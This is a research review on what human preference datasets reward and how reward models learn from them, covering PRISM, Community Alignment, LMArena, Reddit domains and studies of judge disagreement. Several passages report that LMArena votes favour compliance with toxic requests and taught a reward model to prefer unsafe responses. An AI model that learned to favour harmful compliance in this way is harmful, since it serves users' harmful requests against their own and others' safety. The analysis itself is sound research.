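The features also show which preferences a dataset can measure, without using the labels. PRISM and Community Alignment make a good comparison because both projects gave people the same instruction for starting conversations about their values.

The resulting features have little in common across datasets. In PRISM, many concern whether a response engages with the question at all, how neutral it sounds, or whether it mentions being an AI. In Community Alignment, they concern the content of the advice, such as whether it emphasises luxury, community, technology or the environment.

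The likely cause is how each project generated its responses. PRISM's opening responses came from different language models, so one might decline a question about abortion while another answered it. Kirk and colleagues also told the models to stay within 50 words, which leaves little room for differences in content. Community Alignment's responses came from a single model instructed to represent diverse values. They nearly always answer the question, and do so in a similar style but from different angles.

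PRISM participants disliked refusals, with a win-rate change of −14 for refusing to give a view on a controversial topic. None of the 31 named features in Community Alignment is about refusal. Community Alignment's judges may dislike refusals just as much, but they had few chances to show it.

Zhang and colleagues showed that this limit affects what a language model can learn. They kept PRISM's prompts and had GPT-4o label every pair according to one fixed value, such as a preference for traditional views, so that only the responses varied. Language models fine-tuned on PRISM's original responses expressed the chosen value more strongly than the model before fine-tuning only about half the time, no better than chance. When one model wrote deliberately varied responses instead, the figure rose to between 70% and 90%. GPT-4o both labelled the data and graded the results, but it did so in every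 condition, so its errors are unlikely to explain the difference.

### What people like in most datasets, and what reverses

Each dataset has its own autoencoder, so "informal" in one list of features may not mean quite the same as "informal" in another. To make the datasets comparable, Movva and colleagues picked 12 descriptions general enough to apply to any of them. GPT-5-mini marked which response fitted each description better in 10,000 random pairs of responses from each of five datasets. The researchers ran the same regression on these marks, again controlling for length, and left out any feature that was too rare in a dataset.

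Across the datasets, people prefer direct, relevant answers, and they prefer structured formatting to plain paragraphs. In Community Alignment, concrete and practical answers have a win-rate change of +36, and using paragraphs instead of lists has a change of −48, which means the response in paragraphs wins only about 26% of the time. Headings, lists and bold text have a change of +19 on LMArena, and concise, direct advice has a change of +31 on Reddit. The preference for direct answers is weaker in HH-RLHF, where giving advice instead of asking a clarifying question has a change of +7, although responses that express uncertainty or deflect the question do noticeably worse (−14).

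These preferences have exceptions. In PRISM, a single response without lists or steps has a small positive estimate (+5), perhaps because a 50-word answer has little to put in a list. LMArena has a similar estimate for responses without lists or multiple options (+6), even though its visitors like Markdown. People may like visible structure in long, complicated answers and find it unnecessary in others.

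Other preferences change direction:

| Feature | Where it helps | Where it hurts |
|---|---|---|
| A joke instead of advice | Reddit (+3), LMArena | HH-RLHF |
| An informal tone | LMArena, Reddit (+7) | PRISM, where a neutral, formal tone has +9 |
| A critical stance that stresses harms | Reddit | Community Alignment, where optimism without critique has +12 |
| Refusing a harmful request | PKU-SafeRLHF, where complying has −34; HH-RLHF, where complying has −14 | LMArena, where refusing has −31 |

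For jokes, tone and critical stance, the directions come from the comparison with a common LLM judge. The numbers come from each dataset's own features, which are worded differently, so they are only a rough guide to size. The row on refusals is based entirely on those separate features.

The directions of the effects are also more comparable than their sizes because Movva and colleagues selected pairs differently across datasets. From PRISM they used only the best-rated and worst-rated responses in each turn. From Reddit they used only pairs in which the winning comment had at least 10 upvotes and at least twice as many as the other. Both rules discard close calls, which probably makes the effects look larger.

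The same LLM judge identifies jokes in every dataset, so "joke" has one definition, but the jokes themselves differ. People wrote the Reddit comments, often for strangers, while language models wrote nearly all the responses in the other four datasets. Reddit users may therefore have better jokes to choose from. They also vote on answers to other people's questions, and a reader who doesn't need the advice is free to prefer the joke. The reversal could come from the questions, the responses, how the labels were produced or the people who judged them, and this comparison can't separate these causes.

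Wedgwood and colleagues compared several datasets by having the same judge, GPT-5.1, choose between the two texts in each pair. It agreed with the human choice in roughly 70% of pairs from Community Alignment, LMArena and PRISM, but in only about 30% of pairs from two Reddit forums, one for legal advice and one for academic advice. On the academic forum, people tended to favour short, informal comments, whereas GPT-5.1 favoured long, formal ones. If GPT-5.1 applied much the same standards everywhere, Reddit voters must reward something different from what people reward in the other datasets.

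However, the 30% figure is so far below chance that reversing GPT-5.1's verdicts would predict the Reddit votes fairly well. People and a language model may really disagree that consistently about legal and academic advice, but swapped labels would produce the same result, so the figure needs an independent check.

### Two large effects that are easy to misread

The strongest effect on LMArena is a dislike of refusals, with a win-rate change of −31. A response that refuses wins only about 35% of the time against one of equal length that doesn't. When Movva and colleagues read the pairs with the largest values for this feature, they found that visitors overwhelmingly chose responses that complied with toxic requests over ones that refused. Two more of the five strongest features on LMArena raise similar concerns. Visitors dislike cautious, noncommittal wording (−21) and responses that avoid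 sexual content (−14). The preference for sexual content remained when the researchers removed every pair that contained an explicit refusal, so it isn't just a side effect of disliking refusals.

The refusal feature is active in 16% of LMArena pairs, often because a visitor asked for something that at least one model refused to provide. As one would expect, these visitors voted for the model that gave them what they had asked for, but this doesn't show that most LMArena visitors want harmful content. In HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, by contrast, judges assessed harm. The effect of refusals may therefore change direction between the datasets as much because the tasks differ as because the people do.

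*Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) describes a user study in which people reacted badly to refusals, as LMArena voters do. Compared with full compliance, direct refusals drew the most negative reactions of all the strategies tested, and partial compliance, in which the model gives some of what the user asked for, drew the least negative. The model's strategy accounted for about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate people found a response, while the user's intent accounted for almost none. If this holds on LMArena, part of the −31 may be a reaction to curt refusals, and a tactful response that offered some safe help might lose less often.

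Some of the refusals are also debatable. In one pair, a visitor asked for an interview with the sole survivor of a plane crash, hinting heavily that she had eaten the other passengers. One model wrote the scene, and the other declined because the story implied harmful acts. Movva and colleagues list the scene as unsafe, but many people would call it dark comedy. The feature combines refusals that prevent harm with refusals that merely annoy, so its single win-rate change can't show how people feel about each kind.

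In Community Alignment, sustainability scored −34, probably because judges were rejecting responses that didn't address the request. For example, someone who asked for elegant outfits for a formal event got a recommendation to rent or buy second-hand, and a beginner who wanted to build a website got advice on green hosting. Hostility to environmental concerns would be a surprising explanation, since 75% of the judges described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning.

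The dataset's other features support this reading. Responses also did better when they *didn't* emphasise community (+20), technological solutions (+19) or economics (+14), and those that offered cultural or spiritual reflections in place of practical details did much worse (−25). The judges probably disliked any theme imposed on an unrelated question, rather than all these subjects themselves. The instruction to write responses with diverse values probably created many such responses. If so, the technique that made value preferences measurable also produced this apparent dislike.

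A reward model could still learn to penalise sustainability in any context if nearly every response about it in the training data loses. It may then give a low score to a good answer about home insulation when the user has asked how to cut emissions. The overall figure of −34 averages across prompts about the environment and all other prompts, so a direct test would compare how sustainability affects preferences in each group.

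### Changing what the reward model learns

If the dislike of refusals makes reward models unsafe, changing the relevant labels should make them safer. Movva and colleagues swapped the labels on the LMArena pairs with the largest values of the refusal feature, so that the refusal counted as the chosen response. They trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on the edited data and tested it on RewardBench 2, where random guessing scores 25%.

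With the original labels, the reward model was right on only 8.9% of the safety questions. This is far below chance, so it had learned to favour unsafe responses. After 1,000 swaps, its accuracy on these questions rose to 46.2%. Accuracy on the other parts of the test, including mathematics and instruction-following, stayed within the original model's margin of error.

This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the labels and the model's behaviour changed as predicted. It shows that the refusal pairs teach a reward model to favour unsafe responses, but not that refusals caused the visitors' votes. The improved model still gets more than half the safety questions wrong. The swaps also reverse the choices of about 1,000 visitors, so although a developer may have good reason to make them, the edited labels no longer record human preferences.

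The same swaps change the LMArena rankings, which rate chatbots by their wins and losses. Of 30 chatbots, 16 moved by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro. Under the usual rating formula, a 112-point lead corresponds to winning about 66% of the time, so a chatbot's willingness to comply with such requests can noticeably affect its rank.

Swapping labels would be the wrong remedy for sustainability, since the judges had good reason to reject advice on green hosting. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, describe several ways to stop a model from learning an unwanted feature, including one that leaves the labels alone and corrects the reward:

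$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\, s(x,y)$$

Here *r* is the original reward for response *y* to prompt *x*, *s* measures how strongly the response shows the feature, and *λ* sets the size of the correction. Subtracting a suitable multiple of the cheerfulness score cancels an unintended bonus for cheerfulness, and adding one cancels an unintended penalty.

Bhalla and colleagues tested such methods by planting traits like cheerfulness and overconfidence in a small share of a language model's training data. Correcting the reward, steering the model's internal representations, and adding a request for the trait to the training prompts each substantially reduced the planted traits. The added request lets the model attribute the trait to the request. Deleting individual words or word fragments that showed the trait was less reliable when the trait was spread through the whole response.

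The same correction would remove a blanket penalty on sustainability, but it would not teach a reward model to recognise when the subject is relevant. To learn that, the model needs pairs in which people asked about the environment and the better response discussed it.

### What the comparison leaves out

The win-rate changes are correlations. Each regression controls only for length, so when two features tend to occur together, one preference can affect the figures for both. In Community Alignment, for example, the feature for practical answers (+36) also covers not turning a request into an ethical or systemic critique. The response about green hosting counts towards the −34 for sustainability and probably also counts against the practical-answers feature. The strongest features are not all duplicates, though. When Movva and colleagues put the ten strongest from each of five datasets into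 joint regressions, 47 of the 50 still predicted choices. In a separate comparison, their method found 43 such features and Inverse Constitutional AI found 28.

The method also leaves out the prompt, because the autoencoder receives only the difference between the responses. When Movva and colleagues added the prompt to the embeddings and allowed the effect of a response to depend on it, the average AUC rose only from 0.717 to 0.726. They suggest that a response often reveals the question, for example by opening with a mention of a trip to Rome on a budget. The gain on HH-RLHF was larger, from 0.647 to 0.674.

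These small gains may understate how much the prompt matters. Wedgwood and colleagues predicted the verdicts of three LLM judges with an AUC of 0.61 to 0.66 using sparse features of the response difference. The AUC rose to between 0.81 and 0.84 when they used a neural network trained on embeddings of the prompt and both responses. Some of the improvement must come from training the network on the verdicts themselves and from its ability to represent more complicated patterns. But the network could also learn that the same feature is welcome after one prompt and unwelcome after another, which a single win-rate change per feature cannot express. The network was harder to interpret, since at most 6 of the 32 features drawn from it had descriptions that passed the test.

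The results also cover only part of each dataset. Movva and colleagues removed non-English prompts so that they and the outside researchers could check the features. According to Zhang and colleagues, 66% of the comparisons in Community Alignment are not in English, so the findings on sustainability and formatting come from a minority of that dataset.

The seven-dataset comparison excluded questions with objectively correct answers, which removed mathematics and code, so it offers no evidence about which features people reward in those domains. Text embeddings are unlikely to show which response is objectively correct, but features from inside a language model may do better. *SparseRM* (2025) builds a reward model from such features. On a truthfulness test, four of its ten most important features related directly to whether a statement was correct, including one that responded to untrue remarks.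 Recognising a false statement is still easier than finding a mistake in a proof or a program.

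## Which features matter in every domain, and which only in some?

In most domains, people favour answers that sound knowledgeable, confident and clear. Other features matter in only a few domains, such as whether a programming answer can stand on its own, or whether legal advice avoids self-promotion. Calderon, Ein-Dor and Reichart (2025), in *Multi-Domain Explainability of Preferences*, separated the general features from the domain-specific ones by fitting one regression to eight domains at once. Giving each domain its own weights made predictions about three percentage points more accurate. Part of that modest gain may come from differences in who judged each domain rather than differences in subject matter.

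Calderon and colleagues score every domain on the same list of features, which they call concepts, so they don't have to match features across datasets afterwards, as Movva and colleagues did.

### Where the pairs come from

| Domain | Source | What the label records |
|---|---|---|
| General questions, travel, food, law, recommendations of books and films | Reddit | Readers' votes |
| Software | Stack Overflow, a question site for programmers | Users' votes |
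| PKU (safety) | The dataset behind *Safe RLHF* | Crowdworkers' rankings |
| UltraFeedback | Responses from many language models | GPT-4's scores |

For the Reddit and Stack Overflow pairs, the chosen response needed at least 15 upvotes and at least twice as many as the rejected one. It also had to be posted later, so its lead couldn't come from having more time to collect votes. Calderon and colleagues also matched the two responses on length. This removes a familiar confounder, but these six domains therefore can't be used to test whether people prefer longer answers.

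For each domain, the researchers used 400 pairs to find features and another 400 to fit and test the regression. They explained 12 sets of labels on these pairs: the original labels, the verdicts of nine LLM judges (five models, some prompted in several styles), and the choices of two reward models. They call the original labels "human", although GPT-4 produced the ones for UltraFeedback.

### From pairs to feature scores

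The method has four stages, and a language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, does most of the work in the first two.

For each domain, the researchers gave Gemini 300 batches of five preference pairs. The pairs in a batch often shared a topic or task. For each batch, Gemini generated ten features that might explain the choices. It often generated obvious features such as clarity and helpfulness, so the researchers instructed it to avoid ten of these in half the batches. After they merged duplicates, 624 features remained.

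Seventy-five features count as shared, meaning Gemini proposed them in at least four of the eight domains. The rest each belong to one to three domains. Law has the fewest of these, at 58, and UltraFeedback has the most, at 151.

"Shared" therefore describes how often a language model proposed a feature, not how widely people reward it. In a trial run, Calderon and colleagues replaced the human labels with those of another Gemini model and got mostly the same features. They suspect that the features Gemini proposes come from the texts and depend little on which response won. The list is best read as a set of ways responses differ, and only the regression can show which differences predict choices.

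**Scoring the pairs.** Gemini then scored each pair on the features it considered relevant to the prompt, and every other feature got a zero. The researchers tried two kinds of score. For *comparison scores*, Gemini saw both responses and recorded 1 if the first fitted the feature better, −1 if the second did, and 0 for a tie. It compared them in both orders, and the score was 0 if the verdict changed with the order. For *rating scores*, Gemini rated each response separately from 1 to 7, and the score was the difference between the ratings. If one answer to a legal question got 6 for source reliability and the other got 2, the pair's rating score would be 4, but its comparison score would be at most 1.

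Six people checked the comparisons by judging 40 pairs on ten features each. Their average agreement with one another was only 0.27 on Cohen's kappa. Gemini agreed with their majority verdict at 0.33, so it is a reasonable substitute for a single annotator. But readers often disagree about which of two answers shows more "authority", and the regression relies on these vague judgements.

### Splitting each weight in two

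The third stage is a logistic regression in which every feature has two weights. The *shared weight* is the same in all domains, and the *domain-specific weight* adds to it or subtracts from it in one domain. The regression finds the weights that minimise this quantity:

$$\sum_{d=1}^{D}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{n_d} \ell\big(y_i,\,(b+s_d)\cdot x_i\big)+\alpha\sum_{i=1}^{n_d}\ell\big(y_i,\,b\cdot x_i\big)\right]+\lambda_b\lVert b\rVert_1+\lambda_s\sum_{d=1}^{D}\lVert s_d\rVert_1$$

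Here *D* is the number of domains, *n* with the subscript *d* is the number of pairs in domain *d*, and *x* holds the feature scores of one pair. The label *y* is 1 if the judge chose the first response and −1 otherwise. The shared weights are *b*, and *s* with the subscript *d* holds the weights specific to domain *d*. The loss ℓ(*y*, *z*) = log(1 + exp(−*yz*)) is the Bradley–Terry loss used to train reward models, applied to a weighted sum of features. The four terms do different jobs:

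- The first term measures how badly the full weights, *b* + *s*, predict choices within each domain.
- The second measures how badly the shared weights predict the same choices alone. Its importance, α, was 1/8 in the main experiments.
- The third adds up the absolute sizes of the shared weights. It pushes weak ones to exactly zero, which keeps the explanation short.
- The fourth does the same for the domain-specific weights.

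The penalties and the extra loss are necessary because the data don't determine how to split a feature's weight between its shared and domain-specific parts. A shared weight of 0.08 plus a legal weight of 0.06 predicts legal choices exactly as well as a shared weight of 0 plus a legal weight of 0.14. The penalties favour using one shared weight for a feature that works similarly in every domain. In the explanations that Calderon and colleagues analyse, one shared weight carries the same penalty as four domain-specific weights of the same size.

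The split between shared and domain-specific features depends on how the researchers set the penalties. In one check on the human labels, a very light penalty on domain-specific weights left 11 shared features with nonzero weights and an average of 53 domain-specific weights per domain. Raising that penalty 16-fold left 26 shared features and no domain-specific weights. Calderon and colleagues found that the leading features stayed roughly the same, so the top of each list is more trustworthy than the number of features on it.

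### Reading the weights

The last stage converts weights into *lift*, the relative rise in the probability of being chosen when a feature's score goes up by one unit. If the current probability is *p*, a small addition δ to the weighted sum raises it by about *p*(1 − *p*)δ, which is (1 − *p*)δ as a fraction of *p*. Every pair enters the data in both orders, so 1 − *p* averages one half. This gives:

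$$\text{lift in percent} \approx 50\,(b + s_d)$$

In an invented example, a feature has a shared weight of 0.08 and a law-specific weight of 0.06. Its lift in law is 50 × (0.08 + 0.06) = 7%, with 4 points from the shared weight and 3 from the law-specific weight. Lift is relative, so one extra unit of the feature raises the chance of winning an evenly balanced pair from 50% to 53.5%. In a domain where the specific weight is −0.08, the two weights cancel and the feature has no effect.

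For rating scores, one unit is one point on the seven-point scale. A response that scores three points higher on this hypothetical feature would win about 60% of otherwise even comparisons.

### How much do domain-specific weights add?

Calderon and colleagues compared their regression with simpler versions. For each test within known domains, they trained on 2,800 pairs and tested on 400, and averaged the results over 25 random splits. For an unseen domain, they trained on the other seven and used only the shared weights. These are the accuracies for the human labels, using comparison scores:

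| Regression | Known domains | Unseen domain |
|---|---|---|
| Shared and domain-specific weights | 65.5% | 62.9% |
| The same, without the extra loss for shared weights | 65.1% | 62.1% |
| Shared weights only | 62.3% | 62.3% |
| A separate regression for each domain | 63.6% | – |

Guessing gives 50%, and shared weights alone achieve 12.3 of the 15.5 points that the full regression gains over that. Domain-specific weights add the other 3.2, but the comparison doesn't show how much of this comes from weighting shared features differently in different domains and how much comes from features that the shared-only version leaves out, such as those about recipes.

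The shared weights also transfer well, since the shared-only regression is as accurate on an unseen domain as on the domains it trained on. The full regression does only 0.6 points better on an unseen domain, as expected, because it has no weights specific to that domain.

Neural reward models may transfer less well than regressions on a few dozen general features, because a network that reads the full text can more easily learn patterns specific to one subject. Stanford, which published the original Reddit preference dataset, warns that a model fine-tuned on votes from a cooking forum will do poorly on a forum about cars.

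The full regression reaches 66.0% accuracy with rating scores, instead of 65.5%. The paper's text swaps these two figures, but its tables consistently give them as stated here, and the accuracies for the eight domains average to the same values. For the shared-only regression on rating scores, the tables give both 63.6% and 63.9%.

The choice of score matters more for individual domains. Subtracting the shared-only accuracy from the full regression's accuracy gives the gain from domain-specific weights, in percentage points:

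| Domain | Comparison scores | Rating scores |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | +6.4 | 0.0 |
| Software | +5.8 | −0.8 |
| Food | +5.0 | +4.2 |
| UltraFeedback | +4.5 | +4.4 |
| Travel | +2.4 | +3.0 |
| PKU | +1.7 | +3.1 |
| General | +0.1 | −0.7 |
| Law | −0.3 | +3.8 |

Software seems to need its own weights under only one of the two kinds of score, and law only under the other. Only food and UltraFeedback gain at least four points under both. Neither column alone is enough to conclude that preferences in software or law are unusual.

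The samples are too small for finer conclusions. With 400 pairs, an accuracy of 65% has a margin of error of nearly 5 points either way. Comparing two regressions on the same pairs is more precise, but the 25 splits reuse the same 3,200 pairs, so they can't correct for an unlucky selection of pairs. A difference of 0.6 points on unseen domains could easily be due to chance.

Small samples also put the separate regressions at a disadvantage. Each had about 350 training pairs and often well over 100 features. With more data, they might match or outperform the combined regression. Stanford reports 72–73% accuracy for a network fine-tuned on its Reddit training data, which contains nearly 350,000 pairs. Those pairs are different and their lengths aren't matched, but the result suggests that Reddit votes contain more predictable structure than can be learned from 3,200 pairs.

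The regression scored 66.0% on its own 3,200 pairs, matching the best of the less transparent methods, a vote among eight Gemini 1.5 Flash prompts with ten example pairs each. A fine-tuned Llama model scored 65.8%, and the two ready-made reward models scored below 59%.

### What people reward everywhere

For the human labels, the shared features with the most weight are depth of knowledge, confidence, expertise, clarity and authority. Engagement, justification, critical thinking, tangibility and source reliability are the rest of the top ten. Most of the ten describe how expert an answer seems.

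Every domain adds features of its own. Those with high weights for the human labels include:

- **General questions:** fluency
- **Software:** whether the answer is self-contained
- **Law:** avoiding self-promotion
- **Food:** suggestions for modifying a recipe
- **Travel:** encouragement
- **Recommendations:** evidence
- **UltraFeedback:** meeting the stated requirements, and plausibility
- **PKU:** subtlety

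A feature shared across domains can still matter more in some than in others. Confidence ranks first in law and food, but only sixth for general questions, behind fluency and four others.

Calderon and colleagues found that accuracy and factuality are among GPT-4o's strongest shared features, but that people gave them no shared weight. They suggest this is because most Reddit voters are not experts. These voters can recognise an answer that *sounds* expert but often can't check its content, which a language model is better placed to do. The Stanford researchers similarly caution that the preferred comment in their Reddit data is not necessarily the more factual one, and that most comments cite no sources. Consistent with this, Hosking and colleagues found in an experiment that assertive answers distorted people's judgements of errors.

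However, finding that a feature has no weight doesn't show that it has no influence. Accuracy is among the ten strongest features for recommendations, so people in at least one domain seem to respond to it. Factuality is in the top ten for UltraFeedback, but GPT-4 produced those labels, and Cui and colleagues had explicitly asked it to score truthfulness and honesty.

The penalty can also hide an effect. If accurate answers almost always show depth of knowledge too, the regression can predict votes almost as well from depth alone, and the penalty then pushes the weight on accuracy to zero. The accuracy scores also come from Gemini, and if they were wrong about which answer was correct, voters who knew better would seem indifferent to accuracy. The result is good evidence that apparent expertise predicts votes better than a language model's estimate of correctness does, but weaker evidence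 that people don't care whether an answer is true.

### Testing the explanations

Calderon and colleagues tested whether the features matter to LLM judges and reward models by changing the responses. They took the four features with the largest weights for a judge in each domain and asked another language model to answer 400 new prompts with those features in mind. The judge then compared these answers with ordinary ones. Gemini 1.5 Pro preferred GPT-4o-mini's guided answers 85.9% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 65.1% when the guidance used four random features. Across three judges and two answering models, the preference rate was 10 to 21 percentage points higher with the top-weighted features than with random ones.

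A second test measured agreement with the human labels. LLM judges sometimes change their verdict when the order of the two responses is swapped, and Gemini 1.5 Flash did so on 21.3% of pairs. When it was told to judge these pairs again by the four features that people weighted most, its agreement with the human labels rose by 2.9 points, compared with 1.8 for random features. Using the features that people weighted most *relative to the judge* raised agreement by 5.2 points on these pairs, or about 1.1 points over all pairs.

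The evidence is therefore much better for explanations of artificial judges' preferences than for explanations of people's. No one edited responses to add confidence or depth and then asked people to choose again, and Calderon and colleagues state that their method doesn't identify causes.

### Is it the domain or the judge?

When the regression weights features differently for food and software, the subject is only one possible reason. The judges and their tasks also differ between domains. Reddit readers vote for whatever they like, Stack Overflow users are mostly looking for working code, and GPT-4 followed a scoring guide.

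PKU shows that changing the annotation task can reverse a preference label even when the domain and the crowdworkers stay the same. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) asked crowdworkers to rank the same two responses separately for helpfulness and for harmlessness. In one example, the prompt asks for advice on becoming a serial killer. A well-organised response that complies ranks higher for helpfulness, while one that refuses and mentions the legal risks ranks higher for harmlessness.

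Calderon and colleagues describe PKU only as a safety-focused preference dataset, but its feature weights suggest that the human labels are for helpfulness. Safety is not among the ten strongest features for those labels, yet it ranks first or second for GPT-4o and both reward models. Labels for harmlessness would be unlikely to produce that result. Safety's absence from the top ten may therefore reflect the question the crowdworkers answered, rather than how much people value safety in this domain.

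Calderon and colleagues' results help to separate the effect of the domain from that of the judge, because each LLM judge and reward model assessed pairs from all eight domains. Any instructions it had stayed the same across domains. For these 11 judges and models, domain-specific weights on average raised accuracy by only 0.5 points with comparison scores and did not raise it with rating scores. For the human labels, which come from different populations, the gains were 3.2 points and a little over 2, respectively. This gap would be expected if much of the apparent effect of domain came from changing judges.

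Another possible explanation is that a language model applies much the same standards to a recipe and a legal question, while people adjust theirs. The feature scores also come from a language model, so they probably describe other language models' standards better than people's.

The second comparison covers only the five Reddit domains, which share a voting system and a rule for selecting pairs. Domain-specific weights still raise accuracy there by an average of 2.7 points with comparison scores and 2.1 with rating scores, so mixing Reddit with safety annotators and GPT-4 can't explain those gains. But a food forum and a legal forum have different readers, so the gains could come from either the subject or the readership. Separating the two would require having the same people judge pairs from every domain.

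Reddit votes are also not independent judgements because, according to Stanford, scores are public and a high score attracts further votes. Reddit's users are disproportionately male and from Western, English-speaking countries. When five of the eight domains come from Reddit, a "shared" weight may partly reflect what Reddit users have in common.

### Reddit communities as domains

*PrefPalette* (Li, Sclar and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, treats each of 45 Reddit communities as a domain with its own norms. It uses 19 features, chosen in advance, to predict which of two comments got more votes. Nine are aspects of how people communicate, such as formality, sarcasm, humour and empathy. The other ten are the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's basic human values, including tradition, security, achievement and hedonism.

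Li and colleagues measured each feature by having a large Llama model rewrite comments at five levels of it while keeping the rest of the meaning the same. They then trained a small model for each feature to tell which of two versions had more of the feature. These small models were right at least 98% of the time on new rewrites. Real comments are harder to compare because they can differ in several ways at once.

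The preference model combines its own representation of the post and comment, *h*, with the representations from the 19 small models:

$$h' = h + \gamma \sum_{i=1}^{19} a_i h_i, \qquad a_i = \frac{e^{q_i}}{\sum_{k=1}^{19} e^{q_k}}$$

The model uses the text to calculate a relevance score *q* for each feature, then turns these scores into attention weights, *a*, which are positive and sum to 1. Equal attention would give each feature about 5%. The parameter γ sets how much the features contribute overall. During training, the researchers hide the features more and more often so that the finished model can work without them.

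Averaging the attention weights over a community produces a profile of the features the model attends to there. In r/AskHistorians, the model attends most to verbosity and stimulation (the value of novelty and excitement), and least to security and power. Sarcasm and directness get the most attention in r/MaliciousCompliance, where people tell stories about causing trouble by following orders to the letter, and hedonism and tradition get the most in r/femalefashionadvice. Supportiveness gets more attention in r/raisedbynarcissists than in any other community.

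Stimulation comes closest to being a shared feature here. It gets the most attention in r/confession, in a forum about the television series *Black Mirror*, and even in r/humor, where humour comes third.

An attention weight shows that the model uses a feature, but not whether people like or dislike it. Li and colleagues checked this for r/AskHistorians, where comment length had a slight positive correlation with votes (0.12), compared with −0.06 in r/HighQualityGifs. Four annotators also compared 100 pairs of comments for how stimulating they were, and the correlation with votes was 0.10. Chance alone often produces a correlation of that size in 100 pairs, so the profiles are plausible but only weakly confirmed.

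The model predicted 84.9% of votes on average, from about 69% in r/NoStupidQuestions to 92% in r/confession. Li and colleagues report a 46.6% improvement over GPT-4o, but that is relative to GPT-4o's 57.9%, and the difference is 27 percentage points. Nearly all of it comes from training on Reddit votes. A similarly trained model that was given information about when comments appeared, but none of the 19 features, reached 83.7%.

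The features add more in some communities than in others. In r/humor, the nine features of communication style raised accuracy from 87.3% to 91.8%, while the ten values raised it only to 88.6%. In r/Conservative, either group raised it from 74.5% to 75.4%. These comparisons don't measure the gain from weighting the features differently in each community, so they can't confirm or correct Calderon and colleagues' three points.

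Accuracy fell to 69.3% when a model trained on comments from 2022 predicted votes from January 2023. Much of what it had learned about these communities apparently depended on the topics or habits of that period. It was still only 1.3 points more accurate than the model without the 19 features.

Comparing communities on one platform removes differences in how the labels were collected, but people choose which communities to join, and each community has its own rules. According to Stanford, r/AskHistorians is heavily moderated and expects answers to cite sources. Long answers may do well there because readers enjoy detail, because historical questions need it, or because citations take space. A high attention weight on verbosity is consistent with all three explanations.

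## Why do people who judge the same pair disagree?

People who judge the same pair usually follow the same instructions, but they still disagree because some want a different kind of answer, while others read the request differently, miss a mistake or click without much thought. Ideally, a reward model would learn about the differences in taste and ignore the careless clicks, but both appear in the data as one judge choosing A and another choosing B.

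### What divides the judges

*Diverging Preferences*, by Zhang and colleagues, uses each judge's labels from MultiPref and HelpSteer2, including labels for HelpSteer2 pairs that the published dataset leaves out because the judges disagreed too much. MultiPref has four judges per pair, who said whether their preference was slight or significant. HelpSteer2 has three to five judges per pair, who gave each response a helpfulness score. The paper counts a one-point gap between a judge's two scores as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one.

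A pair counts as diverging if the judges disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them had a significant preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverge. A stricter definition requires a significant preference on both sides. It lowers the rates to 11% in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2, so divergence is then more common in HelpSteer2.

Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

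| Cause | What judges may disagree about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Paragraphs, lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified task | What the user is asking for | 20% | 22% |
| Errors | Whether a response is wrong, and how much it matters | 14% | 24% |
| Aesthetic taste | Which piece of writing is more appealing | 14% | 22% |
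| Refusal against refusal | How to decline | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | Whether a request is too harmful to answer | 16% | 0% |
| Complexity | How much the user already knows | 10% | 10% |
| Compliance against refusal | Whether to answer at all | 5% | 4% |
| Capabilities | Whether the model can do the task | 4% | 4% |

In the verbosity example, someone asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response discusses the factors to consider in 356 words, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on the person. In the format example, both responses compare hot pot from Chongqing and Chengdu. One goes through spiciness, broth and dipping sauces in turn, while the other has a separate heading for each city. The example of an underspecified task is the prompt "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a database system), which the two responses read in different but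 reasonable ways. One introduces itself as a robust and scalable server, and the other displays a command prompt and waits for input.

Three of the researchers then independently coded 50 new pairs from each dataset. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. This is fairly good, given that two coders counted as agreeing only if they chose exactly the same set of causes. Krippendorff's alpha, which gives credit for overlapping sets, was 0.68 for MultiPref and 0.62 for HelpSteer2.

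Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste rather than noise. The samples are small, so the exact percentages are uncertain. For example, a share of 38% in 100 pairs has a margin of error of nearly 10 points either way. The 14% to 24% of cases that involve errors in the responses fit the conclusion less well, because a judge who preferred a faulty response may have missed the fault.

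A more serious limitation is that the researchers coded only pairs on which judges disagreed. Responses often differ in length when judges agree too, so finding a difference in length doesn't show that it caused the split. The coding makes taste a plausible explanation for most splits, but because each judge saw each pair only once, it can't show that the same judges would split the same way again.

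### Which features divide people most?

Movva and colleagues approached the question from the judges' choices. In Community Alignment, many people judged enough pairs for the researchers to estimate individual preferences. An ordinary regression gives a feature the same weight for everyone. A *random-slopes model* gives each judge a separate weight and assumes that these weights follow a bell curve:

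$$P(A \text{ chosen by judge } j) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z + \gamma \ell), \qquad \beta_j \sim N(\beta, \tau^2)$$

Here *z* is how much more of the feature response A has, in standard deviations, and *ℓ* is the difference in length. The average weight β measures what people prefer overall, and the spread τ measures how much they differ. Movva and colleagues ran a regression for each judge and then combined the results, allowing for the uncertainty in each one. Without allowing for uncertainty, judges with few labels would appear to have extreme tastes by chance.

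These five features divided people most:

| Feature | Average weight | Spread | Judges with the opposite preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs instead of a list | −0.37 | 0.42 | 18% |
| Drafted text in prose, without an outline or letter template | −0.25 | 0.22 | 13% |
| Practical suggestions, without an ethical or systemic critique | 0.39 | 0.22 | 4% |
| Sustainability | −0.28 | 0.22 | 10% |
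| Cultural or spiritual reflections instead of practical details | −0.26 | 0.21 | 11% |

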